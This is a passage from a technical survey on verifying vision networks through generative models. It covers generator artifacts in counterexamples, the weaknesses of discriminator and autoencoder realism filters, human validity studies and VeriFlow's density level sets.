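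In this experiment, dReal proved 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. The share of cells with counterexamples rose from 14% to 36%, but the experiments also differ in the network, the tolerance and the range of states, so the latent variable may not be the cause.

For a classifier, the equivalent problem is an image that has changed class while keeping its old label. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy. Starting from an average picture of each digit, they moved along the latent directions that most reduce the classifier's score for that digit, until the score fell to 0.5. This produced noisy pictures and deformed strokes for the digit 4, but pictures of a 3 turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5. The search favours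 any change that lowers the score for "3", and turning the 3 into another digit does so very effectively. They also report that 3 and 9 are harder to classify than 0 and 7 as the pictures move away from the centre of the latent space. For the 3 at least, some of this difficulty may come from pictures that no longer show a 3.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes a simple way to catch the generator's errors. The researchers showed misclassified generated images to 364 people, with two people seeing each image, and asked which class the image belonged to, if any. An answer of "none" suggests an artifact, and a class other than the label suggests that the image and label don't match. The researchers used people because automated validators check only whether an image resembles the training data, so a well-drawn 8 passes even if its label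 is wrong.

### Why the search lands on flawed images

A search for failures can select strongly for artifacts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the images in a latent box are artifacts, and that the network fails on half of these but on only 0.01% of the others. Among a million images, the 10,000 artifacts would cause 5,000 failures and the other 990,000 images would cause 99. About 98% of the failures would therefore be artifacts, even though someone looking through random images would rarely notice one.

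Improving the network raises the share of failures that are artifacts. If it fails a tenth as often on sound images, artifacts account for 99.8% of the failures. With a poor network that fails on 5% of sound images, they would account for only 9%. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) mentions an earlier experiment by Riccio and Tonella that fits this pattern, in which people judged artificial inputs that had caused misbehaviour. The inputs were more likely to be invalid if the system under test was good.

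Artifacts can still cause most of the failures after the generator improves. In the invented example, they would cause 83% of the failures even if the number of artifacts fell to a tenth.

These shares assume random sampling, and a directed search can do worse. A falsifier that follows gradients moves towards failure, so it can reach artifacts that random sampling would almost never hit. For a verifier, a single artifact on which the network fails blocks the proof, however rare.

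In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021) compared the two kinds of search on classifiers that label photographs of faces as male or female. They converted each photograph into latent values, moved these slightly towards the origin, and looked for the smallest further change that altered the classifier's answer. One group of ordinary classifiers labelled 98.4% of the reconstructed photographs correctly. But for about two thirds of the photographs, the search found a misclassified image within about a tenth of the length of a typical latent vector.

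Roughly half of these smallest changes produced visible artifacts, even though the changed latent values are more likely under the prior than the original ones. The starting images looked much like the original photographs, so the search seems to have introduced the flaws. Moving the latent values further towards the origin before the search gave cleaner images. Buzhinsky and colleagues also point out that a changed answer about the gender of a generated face cannot establish a mistake, because the person does not exist and has no true gender.

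There was earlier evidence that failures exist within a generator's range. Defense-GAN protects a classifier by replacing each incoming image with a close match from a generator, which is supposed to remove any adversarial noise. Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018. As Buzhinsky and colleagues recount, Jalal and colleagues broke it in 2019 by searching the latent space for failures while limiting how far the pixels could change. A search restricted to generated images can therefore find more than the network's obvious mistakes, since a generated image can look almost like the original and still fool the classifier.

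Artifacts can also cluster at the moments that decide success or failure. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents a learned simulator that generates video of robots handling objects. The scene is usually stable until the robot touches an object, which may then disintegrate or change into an unrealistic shape. Contact is also when a grasp succeeds or fails, so a careless evaluator could count the simulator's error as the robot's failure. RoboWorld's scoring scheme gives these cases a separate score.

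Testing whether failing images are less realistic than the rest requires enough failures to detect a difference. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate road scenes, 6.58% of which made an object detector fail. Some scenes contained uneven road markings or unnatural text. The paper compared how similar failing and non-failing images were to the original photograph, found no significant difference, and concluded that the failing images were not highly unrealistic compared with the others. The comparison covered 76 images. If the 6.58% refers to the same set, it contained five failures, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

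### Counterexamples with and without a decoder

Despite these problems, searching a generator's inputs gives far better counterexamples than searching over pixels. Toledo and colleagues measured the improvement with four falsifiers based on the FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD attacks, and three verifiers (Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum). They trained 93 generators, 91 for pictures of clothing and two for a drone's camera.

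They ran all seven tools on the 20 clothing requirements, five times each, with and without the small VAE decoder, and scored each counterexample by its average structural similarity to 100 reconstructions from the larger reference VAE. The median similarity was under 0.1 without the decoder, when the tools searched over pixels, and above 0.6 with it. The difference was statistically significant for every tool. The falsifiers' pixel counterexamples looked like random noise. Most of those found with the decoder somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals, and some were clearly identifiable.

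The drone network, DroNet, takes 200 × 200 pixel images and outputs a steering angle and a collision probability. Its ten requirements are based on the idea that the drone should not turn sharply when a collision is unlikely. The verifiers could not handle networks of this size, so Toledo and colleagues used only PGD, again with five runs per requirement.

| Network under test | PGD searches over | Counterexamples found | Similarity score of counterexamples |
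|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Pixels | 85 of 100 | Median under 0.1 (all tools) |
| Clothing | Inputs of a small VAE decoder | 71 of 100 | Median above 0.6 (all tools) |
| DroNet | Pixels | 50 of 50 | Never above 0.11 |
| DroNet | Inputs of a VAE decoder | 28 of 50 | At least 0.42 |
| DroNet | Inputs of a GAN generator | 9 of 50 | At least 0.42 |

The requirements in both experiments compare the network's own outputs with each other, so they need no true label and a state mismatch cannot arise. The drone images could still be artifacts. The VAE produced blurry scenes, and the GAN produced sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features. The VAE results suggest that DroNet has defects on six requirements and the GAN results suggest two, but it is hard to say whether either number is right. Some of the 28 failures may be reactions to blur. The GAN may be unable to generate some real scenes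 on which the drone fails, or it may be harder to search.

Toledo and colleagues argue that if a search finds counterexamples to a requirement in pixel space but not with the decoder, those counterexamples are probably invalid. This is plausible for pictures that look like noise, but it doesn't show that the network meets the requirement on real clothes, because the small decoder may be unable to generate a shoe that violates it. For one requirement, the tools found counterexamples only with the decoder. Those images are also points in pixel space, so the pixel search missed failures it could have found. In either space, failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the network meets the requirement.

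The researchers also tested 90 versions of the decoder with the same classifier and requirements. When the decoders were grouped by number of latent variables, the count of counterexamples ranged from 866 to 1,306 out of a possible 1,500. Among decoders with eight latent variables, the median similarity was 0.58 with one hidden layer, 0.68 with two and 0.79 with four, and the decoders with fewer layers produced more counterexamples. Toledo and colleagues suspect that additional layers restrict the images the decoder can produce. Another possible explanation is that many failures were errors in the decoder's images, since cruder decoders make more of these errors. Either way, the number of failures depends on both the classifier and the decoder, so a failure that recurs with several independently trained decoders deserves more attention than one that appears with a single decoder.

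The counterexamples in the main clothing experiment tended to score higher than the median real test image. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the true distribution. But a generated image can't be more realistic than a real photograph, so the score must also reflect something else, probably the smoothness that images from different VAEs share. Toledo and colleagues left human evaluation of the images to future work.

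### Retesting failures outside the generator

The most direct measure of the problem would be the share of generated failures that recur with a real camera, but such figures are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the physical vehicle, and warns that false alarms direct engineers towards flaws in the simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small physical car and on its digital twin. It identifies conditions under which failures in one setting do not appear in the other, and traces these mismatches to differences in perception, actuation or behaviour. The twin is a conventional simulation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often failures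 from a learned generator recur in the real world.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) measures how much a change of renderer can contribute to an attack's apparent effect. The paper tests a planner that moves a simulated arm until the camera view matches a goal picture. The attack replaces that picture with one in which the arm is slightly displaced. As a control, the researchers rendered the original goal again with their own renderer, without displacing the arm. This alone lowered the planner's success rate from 56.0% to 27.3% over 150 attempts. Most of the damage under the attack therefore came from the renderer, but without the control, all of it would have been attributed to the displaced arm.

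A different approach is to look for the same kind of failure in real recordings. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model to alter driving scenes so that a network misjudges the layout of the road. The researchers then found that the network fails in a similar way on unaltered recordings. This is good evidence that the type of failure is real, but it doesn't show that each generated image is realistic. Two vision-language models judged about 80 to 84% of the generated images realistic, compared with 96.5 to 98.5% of the unaltered ones.

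Robotics researchers have made more systematic comparisons using learned world models, which predict what a camera will see after each action. *WorldFailBench* (2026) runs the same robot controllers in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a physical humanoid robot. Even the world model that tracked success rates best could differ from the reference on how a controller failed. A matching failure rate therefore does not guarantee that the individual failures are genuine.

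World models can also hide failures. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models often showed a robot completing a grasp that had failed in the simulator. Additional training reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

### Sorting the counterexamples

For systems without a camera, software can separate real failures from spurious ones. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searches for failures in a neural network that stands in for a control system, then replays each counterexample in the original system model. If the replay never enters the unsafe region, the procedure removes that counterexample from the search space and searches again, until it finds a real failure or runs out of time or memory.

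This is harder with images for two reasons. Replaying a counterexample requires a camera or a trustworthy simulator. Removing a single point from a latent box achieves little because neighbouring points give nearly the same picture, and removing a whole neighbourhood may discard real failures along with the artifact.

A practical procedure starts by running the generator and the network on the reported point to confirm that a failing image exists. The next step is to measure the state shown in the image without using the network under test. For a runway, one could fit a line to the centreline and calculate the aircraft's position from the camera's geometry, or use a separate estimator whose error on real images is known. If the requested position was 3.0 m, the network estimates 3.8 m and the measurement gives 3.7 m, then the network is off by only 0.1 m and the other 0.7 m is the generator's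 error. At 8 × 16 pixels, the measurement may be too coarse to settle a difference of half a metre, in which case the counterexample remains unexplained.

If the state is right, the next step is to find the nearest real image among the recordings taken from about the same state and test the network on it. If the network fails on that image too, the weakness is real and no further check is needed. If it succeeds, the two images need to be compared. A smear that appears only in the generated image suggests an artifact, but a shadow or a worn marking may be realistic and just missing from the recordings.

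The third check is to recreate the scene in a simulator or on site. The state is fairly easy to reproduce. The latent values are harder, because someone has to look at the picture and work out which conditions it shows, such as low sun or a wet surface. The taxi system's generator learned from X-Plane images, so X-Plane can render the requested position and heading at many times of day and at many points along the runway. Before trusting a recreation, it helps to render some ordinary scenes that the network handles well in the recordings. If the network fails on those too, the simulator has introduced a problem of its own, as the renderer did in *Spoofing the Latent State*.

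The last step is to retest the network on several versions of the recreated scene, with small changes in position and light, because a single picture may miss the detail that caused the failure. If the network fails again, the counterexample stands and the network needs repair. If it succeeds every time, the most likely explanation is an artifact of the generator, though the recreation may still lack something a real runway would have.

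The number of counterexamples to examine depends on what share of them are artifacts. If that share is 98%, a figure invented for illustration, someone who sorts 50 randomly chosen failures has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no real weakness among them.

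## Why discriminators and reconstruction scores are unreliable filters

Sorting counterexamples by hand takes time for every image, so researchers have looked for software that can do it. A realism filter scores each generated image and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. Two easily obtained scores are the output of the GAN's own discriminator, which was trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it.

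### Sorting afterwards or changing the property

An engineer can apply the filter after the search, to the counterexamples that a tool has reported, or write it into the property itself:

for all s in S and all z in Z: if G(s, z) passes the filter, then f(G(s, z)) is acceptable.

A filter can wrongly pass an artifact or wrongly reject an image that a camera could produce. When the filter runs after the search, a false pass wastes a few minutes of someone's time. A false rejection is worse because it hides a real defect, but the property is still unproved, so nobody can claim that the network is safe.

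When the filter is part of the property being verified, wrongly accepting an artifact changes little, because the artifact can block the proof just as it would without a filter. If the filter wrongly rejects a realistic image, the proof no longer covers that image and can succeed even though the network fails on it, with no warning from the verifier.

A filter can only make the property easier to satisfy, because the proof ignores every image the filter rejects. If the filter rejects everything, the property is true of any network. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. At one image per second, the filter would then reject about nine images during a three-minute taxi. These probably include images of glare and standing water, which are rare in training data and also hard for the controller.

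One remedy is to run the same filter on board and stop the aircraft whenever it rejects a camera image. The proof then doesn't need to cover the rejected images, but an aircraft that stopped every 20 seconds would be impractical.

### What a discriminator measures

Let p_real(x) be the probability density of real images at the image x, and p_gen(x) the density of generated ones. Standard GAN training rewards the discriminator D for outputs near 1 on real images and near 0 on generated ones. The image x contributes

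p_real(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the average reward. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_real(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the ideal discriminator is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

If training succeeds completely, the two densities are equal and D(x) is 1/2 for every image that either distribution can produce. The score then cannot distinguish common images from nearly impossible ones.

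The score is a ratio, so it can be high for an image that hardly ever occurs. An image with a real density of 0.001 and a generated density of 0.0001 scores 0.91, although it is extremely unlikely under both distributions. An image with a real density of 1 and a generated density of 10 scores only 0.09. It is a thousand times more common in reality than the first image, but the filter would reject it because the generator produces it too often.

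A trained discriminator can also be far from the ideal one. Images where both densities are close to zero contribute almost nothing to the reward, so training barely constrains the discriminator's output on them. Corners of the latent box produce many such images. In the earlier example with eight Gaussian variables, training almost certainly never included an image from a corner.

In the taxi study, the proofs concern a small network that imitates the original GAN generator, so the GAN's discriminator never trained against that network's errors. The discriminator could still help catch images of the wrong state, since a conditional GAN's discriminator usually receives the state along with the image, while an ordinary reconstruction score does not take the state into account.

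### What reconstruction error measures

An autoencoder is trained only on real images, in the hope that it will rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between an image and its reconstruction would then indicate an artifact.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* examines two filters of this kind, both based on VAEs. SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, fits a distribution to the reconstruction errors on training images. The user chooses what share of familiar images it may reject, and the distribution gives the matching threshold. DAIV also needs a set of images known to be unfamiliar, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the familiar ones.

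Simple images can score well on such filters even if they don't resemble the training data. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces the layout of an 8 × 16 taxi image but not the grain of the tarmac, and so misses each pixel by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared errors add up to about 128 × 0.01 = 1.28. A plain grey rectangle has no grain, so if the decoder can produce uniform grey, the rectangle's error is close to zero and it scores better than every real photograph. Blurry artifacts also have little fine detail to reproduce, which may be why the similarity score of Toledo and colleagues rated many counterexamples above real test images.

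The score can also miss the in-between pictures that a continuous generator produces. Take an autoencoder A that is linear apart from a constant term, and let r(x) = x − A(x) be the part of an image that it fails to rebuild. For a blend of two images,

r(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λ r(x) + (1 − λ) r(y),

so the blend's error is never larger than the larger of the two original errors. If a road sign that reads 30 and one that reads 50 both pass, so does every double exposure of them. Practical autoencoders are not linear and may do better, but they train only on real images, so nothing in their training directly rewards rebuilding blends badly.

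Varied training data weakens the filter further. In their study, Riccio and Tonella found that both VAEs could rebuild almost any picture after training on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks had learned so many edges and textures that they could combine them into unfamiliar scenes. DAIV was tested on celebrity portraits as its unfamiliar images, and their scores overlapped so much with the scores for ImageNet that no threshold separated the two well.

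### An autoencoder inside the property

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, built a verifier for properties that contain neural networks of their own. For example, one network detects stop signs, and the property requires a driving network to slow down whenever the detector finds one. To restrict a property P to familiar images, they use an autoencoder g:

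if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x)).

Here d is the largest difference at any single pixel. The image x can be any pattern of pixels because there is no generator. The tool turns every neuron of both networks into a constraint and uses a solver to search for an image that the autoencoder rebuilds to within ε and that violates P. If no such image exists, the property holds.

The experiments used handwritten digits of 14 × 14 pixels and traffic signs of 16 × 16 pixels. The classifier and the autoencoder each had one hidden layer of ten neurons. The property required the classifier's confidence in its chosen class to exceed δ. Ten values of ε, 20 values of δ, two datasets and five repetitions gave 2,000 problems, and the solver found a counterexample for every one.

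Xie and colleagues also ran the digit problems without the autoencoder test. The counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one that looked close to a real digit. They describe the counterexamples found with the test as much more meaningful and show two of them. The difference is plausible because noise is hard to compress into ten numbers, but two selected pictures that no independent judges assessed are weak evidence.

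The property also concerns low confidence, so a counterexample need not be a classification mistake. A classifier should have low confidence on an image that is a cross between a 4 and a 9. If such an image passes the autoencoder test, the solver reports the classifier's sensible behaviour on a bad image as a violation.

The filter may also reject genuine digits. The autoencoder has ten hidden neurons, so its outputs form a family of at most ten dimensions, and a digit passes only if its reconstruction is within ε of it at all 196 pixels. Xie and colleagues don't report how many genuine digits pass at each ε, so it is unclear how much a successful proof would have covered.

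In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained one detector for each of ten traffic signs and proved that whenever a detector recognises its sign, a separately trained classifier assigns the same label. This holds for every possible 16 × 16 pixel image, a surprisingly strong result for two small networks, which they believe is due to the low resolution. But a detector that never recognises anything would also satisfy the property, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the detectors that would rule this out. Anyone reporting a proof that depends on a filter should state what share of real images pass it, preferably for each range of states.

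In latent-space verification, the filter would be a third network alongside the generator and the controller. The verifier would have to bound the filter's score over each piece of the latent box. If the threshold falls between the bounds, the verifier cannot discard the piece and must either split it further or prove the controller safe there. A filter can therefore be accurate on individual images and still remove few artifacts from the proof.

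### A search for images that fool both networks

When the property includes a filter, the solver must find an image that makes the controller fail and also gets a good score from the filter. The solver therefore searches among the filter's mistakes as well as the controller's. Tests on ordinary samples are weak evidence of how accurate the filter will be on the images such a search finds.

Even ordinary unfamiliar images get through filters fairly often. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, judge an image by how far a classifier's internal representation of it would have to move before the classifier chose another class. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and tested four collections of unfamiliar images for each of three classifiers. On average, 25.8% of the unfamiliar images passed for CIFAR-10 (small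 photographs in ten classes), 13.8% for CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 classes) and 33.6% for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR figures come from whichever of two versions of the method did better.

The averages combine very different results. For CIFAR-100, the better version passed 0.04% of house numbers but 35.5% of the pictures in Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Generator artifacts resemble the training images more closely than house numbers resemble photographs of animals and vehicles, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how many artifacts would pass. Nobody had chosen these pictures to fool the detector. If only one artifact in a thousand passed, random sampling would rarely produce one that did, but a solver needs to find only one that passes and also makes the controller fail.

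Earlier work showed that a search can easily find such images. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, recall an experiment in which an image that resembled noise made a classifier report a cheetah with high confidence. Many detectors of unfamiliar images use this confidence as their score. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers to keep their confidence low on unfamiliar images, with a provable limit that also covers small changes to every pixel. A filter inside a property needs this kind of guarantee, but theirs applies to the neighbourhoods of particular images, and a latent box may contain artifacts far from all of them.

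Xie and colleagues advise training a network that forms part of a property on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared errors. SelfOracle and DAIV instead train the filter on the same images as the classifier. The filter then accurately reflects the classifier's training data, but the two networks are more likely to fail on the same inputs, and the solver would search for exactly those inputs.

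### Automatic filters against human judges

Riccio and Tonella compared the judgments of two filters, SelfOracle and DAIV, with those of people. They used five test generators to produce 1,080 images that made a classifier fail. Each generator produced 100 images of handwritten digits, 100 of house numbers and 20 for ImageNet, except for one that could not run on ImageNet. Two people judged each image, and 220 people took part. They chose the class the image showed or said that it didn't belong to the domain. The researchers discarded images if the two people disagreed about whether they belonged. On the rest, the filters agreed with the people 78% of the time on average.

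The average is misleading for latent-space verification, because only two of the five tools work through a generative model. Sinvad changes latent values, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's first layers. Adding up the published counts for these two tools gives 369 images on which the human judges agreed:

| Filter | Valid images passed | Valid images rejected | Invalid images passed | Invalid images rejected | Agreement with people |
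|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 332 | 11 | 26 | 0 | 90% |
| SelfOracle | 343 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 93% |

Neither filter caught any of the 26 invalid images. SelfOracle passed every image, so its 93% score is just the share of images that people considered valid. DAIV rejected 11 images, all valid. The sample is small, and 21 of the 26 invalid images were house numbers, which can be hard to read even in real photographs. But the result makes sense, because a VAE filter and a generator that learn from the same images learn much the same features.

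Across all five tools, DAIV rejected 256 images, of which people had accepted 216. SelfOracle rejected 136, of which people had accepted 107. Many of these were digits with slight noise in a normally black background, or house numbers redrawn in black and white. Some may still have been unrealistic, because Riccio and Tonella asked whether people could recognise an image, and they point out that a recognisable image can look very unrealistic. As tests of validity, though, the filters were wrong in about four out of five rejections. If the filters had been part of a verified property, each of those errors would have removed a legitimate image from the proof.

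People also gave many valid images a different label from the intended one. They judged 90% of Sinvad's house-number images to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the intended digit. The rest had become other digits, so the classifier may not have misclassified them.

### What people made of newer generators

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* ran the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model for each of five tasks, starting from up to 100 images that the classifier got right. The search kept every latent value within the range observed during the generative model's training. The table shows how many failures from the runs with the larger search step passed the human check. A failure passed if both judges considered the image valid and it still showed the intended class.

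| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

About a third of the failures survived (363 of 1,104). This figure may be too low, since it counts images on which the judges disagreed as failures that did not survive. Riccio and Tonella's study leaves such images out of its percentages, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

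The diffusion model did best on pizzas and worst on digits and house numbers, so a newer generator is not always safer. The researchers suspect that it adapted poorly to greyscale digits because it was originally trained on colour images. Keeping latent values within the observed range also did not prevent invalid images or changed labels.

Kang and colleagues, who developed Sinvad, reached a more favourable conclusion about searching a VAE's latent space. They searched for images on the border between two classes, such as 7 and 9, and compared these with real images and with the results of two attacks that change pixels directly. The study covered 800 images of digits and letters, about 300 people for each of the two datasets, and 18,000 judgements. People rated from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled each of the two classes, and the confusion score was

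5 − |difference between the two ratings|.

Of the four images made from the same starting picture, Sinvad's was the most confusing in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters. Kang and colleagues conclude that the latent space matches human perception well, because images that confuse the network also confuse people.

This agreement is only partly useful for verification, because an image that people find equally like a 7 and a 9 has no clear right answer, so the classifier's choice can hardly count as a mistake. To check that the images were meaningful, the researchers added the two ratings. Sinvad's digits averaged 6.12 and real digits 6.24, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a clear 7 would get 5 + 1 = 6 and an even cross between a 7 and a 9 would get 3 + 3 = 6, so the sum does not separate normal digits from in-between ones. It does rule out noise, which would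 get about 2. The study did not test an automatic filter, so it is not evidence for using one.

More recent generators may produce fewer artifacts. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) keep a diffusion model fixed and adjust a second network attached to it, separately for each test image, until the result makes the system under test fail. They report that people rated the images up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier methods, but this doesn't measure what share of the images a camera could have taken. And because the attached network is adjusted for every image, there is no fixed generator whose whole output a verifier could check.

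Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, got much closer to human judgement by keeping people involved. Their tool judges pairs of a real image and an altered version of it. A simple classifier combines 13 measures of how the two differ, including a VAE's reconstruction error, and the tool refers the pair to a person when the classifier's confidence is too low. Its average accuracy was 97.0% on a public dataset and on pictures of power-grid equipment with simulated fog, rain and snow. Using several measures raised accuracy by 15.0% on average over reconstruction error alone, and asking people added another 7.5%. They also warn that a threshold chosen for one dataset may not suit another.

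This could work well for sorting counterexamples after a search, if a recording from about the same state can replace the original image. It doesn't help inside a property, because the solver would need a person to judge infinitely many images.

Whether an image is valid also depends on the task. The power-grid study rejects an image of a white-out because even an expert could not find an equipment fault in it. That is reasonable for an inspection system, which can wait for better weather. But an aircraft may run into a white-out while taxiing, and its controller must still act safely. A filter that used the inspection standard would remove that case from the proof.

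## Choosing or weighting images by probability

The filters described so far score an image without measuring how often it occurs. A normalizing flow is a generator that gives every image a probability density, so an engineer can either restrict the property to the images with the highest density or keep all images and calculate how probable a failure is.

### Flows and density level sets

A flow is a generator G with an inverse, G⁻¹. It has as many latent variables as the image has pixels, and G⁻¹ maps each image to the one latent point that produces it. A flow for the 8 × 16 taxi images would need 128 latent variables, while the generator of Katz and colleagues has two. But the flow could produce every image of that size, so the engineer would only have to decide which latent points the proof should cover.

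Density is probability per unit of volume. If a flow with one variable triples every distance, it spreads the same probability over three times the length, and the density falls to a third. The change-of-variables formula states this for any number of variables:

p(x) = p_prior(G⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

J is the Jacobian of G⁻¹, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which G⁻¹ scales small volumes near x. Training adjusts G to raise the density at the training images.

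An upper density level set contains every image whose density exceeds a threshold t. The engineer can choose t so that the set contains, say, 90% of what the flow generates, and then try to prove that the network's output is acceptable on the whole set. One reason to choose this set is that no other set with the same probability has a smaller volume. For most flows, though, the set has a complicated shape in latent space because the determinant varies from image to image.

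### VeriFlow step by step

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, designed a flow whose level sets have a simple shape. Its main building block, the additive coupling layer, splits its input into two parts a and b and outputs

a′ = a

b′ = b + m(a)

where m is an ordinary network with piecewise linear layers. To invert the layer, one computes m(a′) and subtracts it from b′. The layer shifts b by an amount that depends on a, but it stretches nothing, so volumes stay the same and the determinant is 1. Other layers multiply the whole input by a fixed invertible matrix, which changes all volumes by the same factor. The complete flow is piecewise affine, meaning that the latent space divides into regions with flat boundaries and G is a linear map plus a constant inside each one. Efficient solvers need this property.

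Because the determinant is the same everywhere, one image is denser than another exactly when its latent point is denser under the prior. The upper level set of images is therefore whatever G produces from an upper level set of the prior. For a Gaussian prior that set is a round ball, which linear constraints cannot describe. Abu Zaid and colleagues use priors whose density depends on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latent variables. The simplest is the Laplace distribution, with a density proportional to

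exp(−|z₁| − |z₂| − … − |z_d|).

Its level sets are L1 balls, which have flat faces. In two dimensions the ball is a diamond.

The last step is to set the radius r, which is a quantile of the norm. With two latent variables, a draw has a norm of at most r with probability

1 − (1 + r) e^(−r).

This probability reaches 90% at r ≈ 3.89, so the latent region is |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 3.89. This diamond has an area of 30.3, while a square that holds 90% of the draws has a half-width of 2.97 and an area of 35.3. The diamond leaves out the square's corners but reaches farther along each axis, which becomes important with more variables. With 100 latent variables, the ℓ₁ ball has 2¹⁰⁰ faces, but a solver can describe it with 201 inequalities by adding one variable for each absolute value.

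### Counterexamples and running times

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained flows for individual handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and a classifier with an accuracy of about 90%. The property was that whenever the classifier answers 7, its confidence exceeds a threshold, and likewise for 8. When the solver could use any 10 × 10 image, its counterexamples were noise. When it had to stay within the densest 1% of the flow's output, they resembled a 7 and an 8. A second experiment looked for overconfidence on atypical images, and there too the flow turned noise into odd-looking digits. (The description is inconsistent about whether that search covered the tail of the distribution or its densest part.)

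This evidence again consists of a few pictures. Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders, as Xie and colleagues used them, give visually similar results, but claim that the flow has the advantage of a threshold that corresponds to a probability.

The running-time experiments used a property that holds, because a solver can stop early if it finds a counterexample. The property was that the classifier labels as 0 every image that the flow for the digit 0 generates from a given region. For classifiers with 1 to 15 layers, both the solver Marabou and ERAN, a tool that computes over-approximations, finished within seconds, though Marabou was up to 70 times slower. The size of the region affected running time more than the number of layers did. Marabou reached its limit of 200 seconds on a region for which ERAN proved the property in 20 milliseconds.

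These proofs covered only part of the 1% ball, because ERAN's shapes cannot represent an L1 ball. So the experiments include no complete proof over a density level set, and even a complete one would have covered only 1% of what the flow generates. Larger images would be harder still, because the number of entries in each layer's invertible matrix is the square of the number of pixels, or 1.6 billion for the 200 × 200 images of the drone study.

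### Dense points that draws never reach

Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return extreme points of the ball, and that these points often give unrealistic images even when the ball holds only the densest 1% of the prior's probability. The ball's shape explains why. With a Laplace prior and 100 latent variables, the 1% ball has a radius of about 78, and at one of its tips a single latent variable is 78 and all the others are zero. The largest of the 100 values in an ordinary draw is about 5, and a given variable exceeds 78 about once in 10³⁴ draws. Yet the tip has the same density as any other point with a norm of 78.

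Their remedy is a prior that draws the norm from a log-normal distribution with a median of about 2.7. The tip of the 1% ball then lies at 0.85, which is still about six times the largest value in an ordinary draw, down from 15 times for the Laplace prior. The new prior also fitted full-size digits better than the Laplace or Gaussian prior, but it did not do better on the three two-dimensional test datasets.

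The centre of the ball causes a different problem. It is the densest point, so every upper level set contains it, but samples almost never fall near it. With 100 Laplace variables, the norm of a sample averages 100 and falls below 50 about three times in ten billion. The region near the centre has so little volume that even a very high density gives it almost no probability. The image G generates from the centre may look fine, but training has hardly tested it. A verifier must still cover the centre, and a failure there blocks the proof even for the strictest threshold.

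*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) recommends checking whether an input belongs to the typical set, which holds nearly all draws, rather than whether its density is high. For 100 Laplace variables, a shell with norms between 84 and 117 contains 90% of the draws. A verifier could use this shell as its latent region, but a convex over-approximation of the whole shell would fill the hole in the middle, so the verifier would have to split the shell into pieces first. The shell also still has tips, since a point with one variable at 100 and the rest at zero has an ordinary norm.

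The same paper reports that the typicality test's success on a given pair of datasets varies drastically between generative models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components. Latent variables are independent under many priors, so a test in latent space has a better justification than one on pixels, provided that G⁻¹ maps real images to latent points that follow the prior. VeriFlow's digits did not quite meet this condition. Their latent norms disagreed with the theoretical distribution in the low quantiles, where a 1% ball lies, so the ball may hold more or less than 1% of the real digits.

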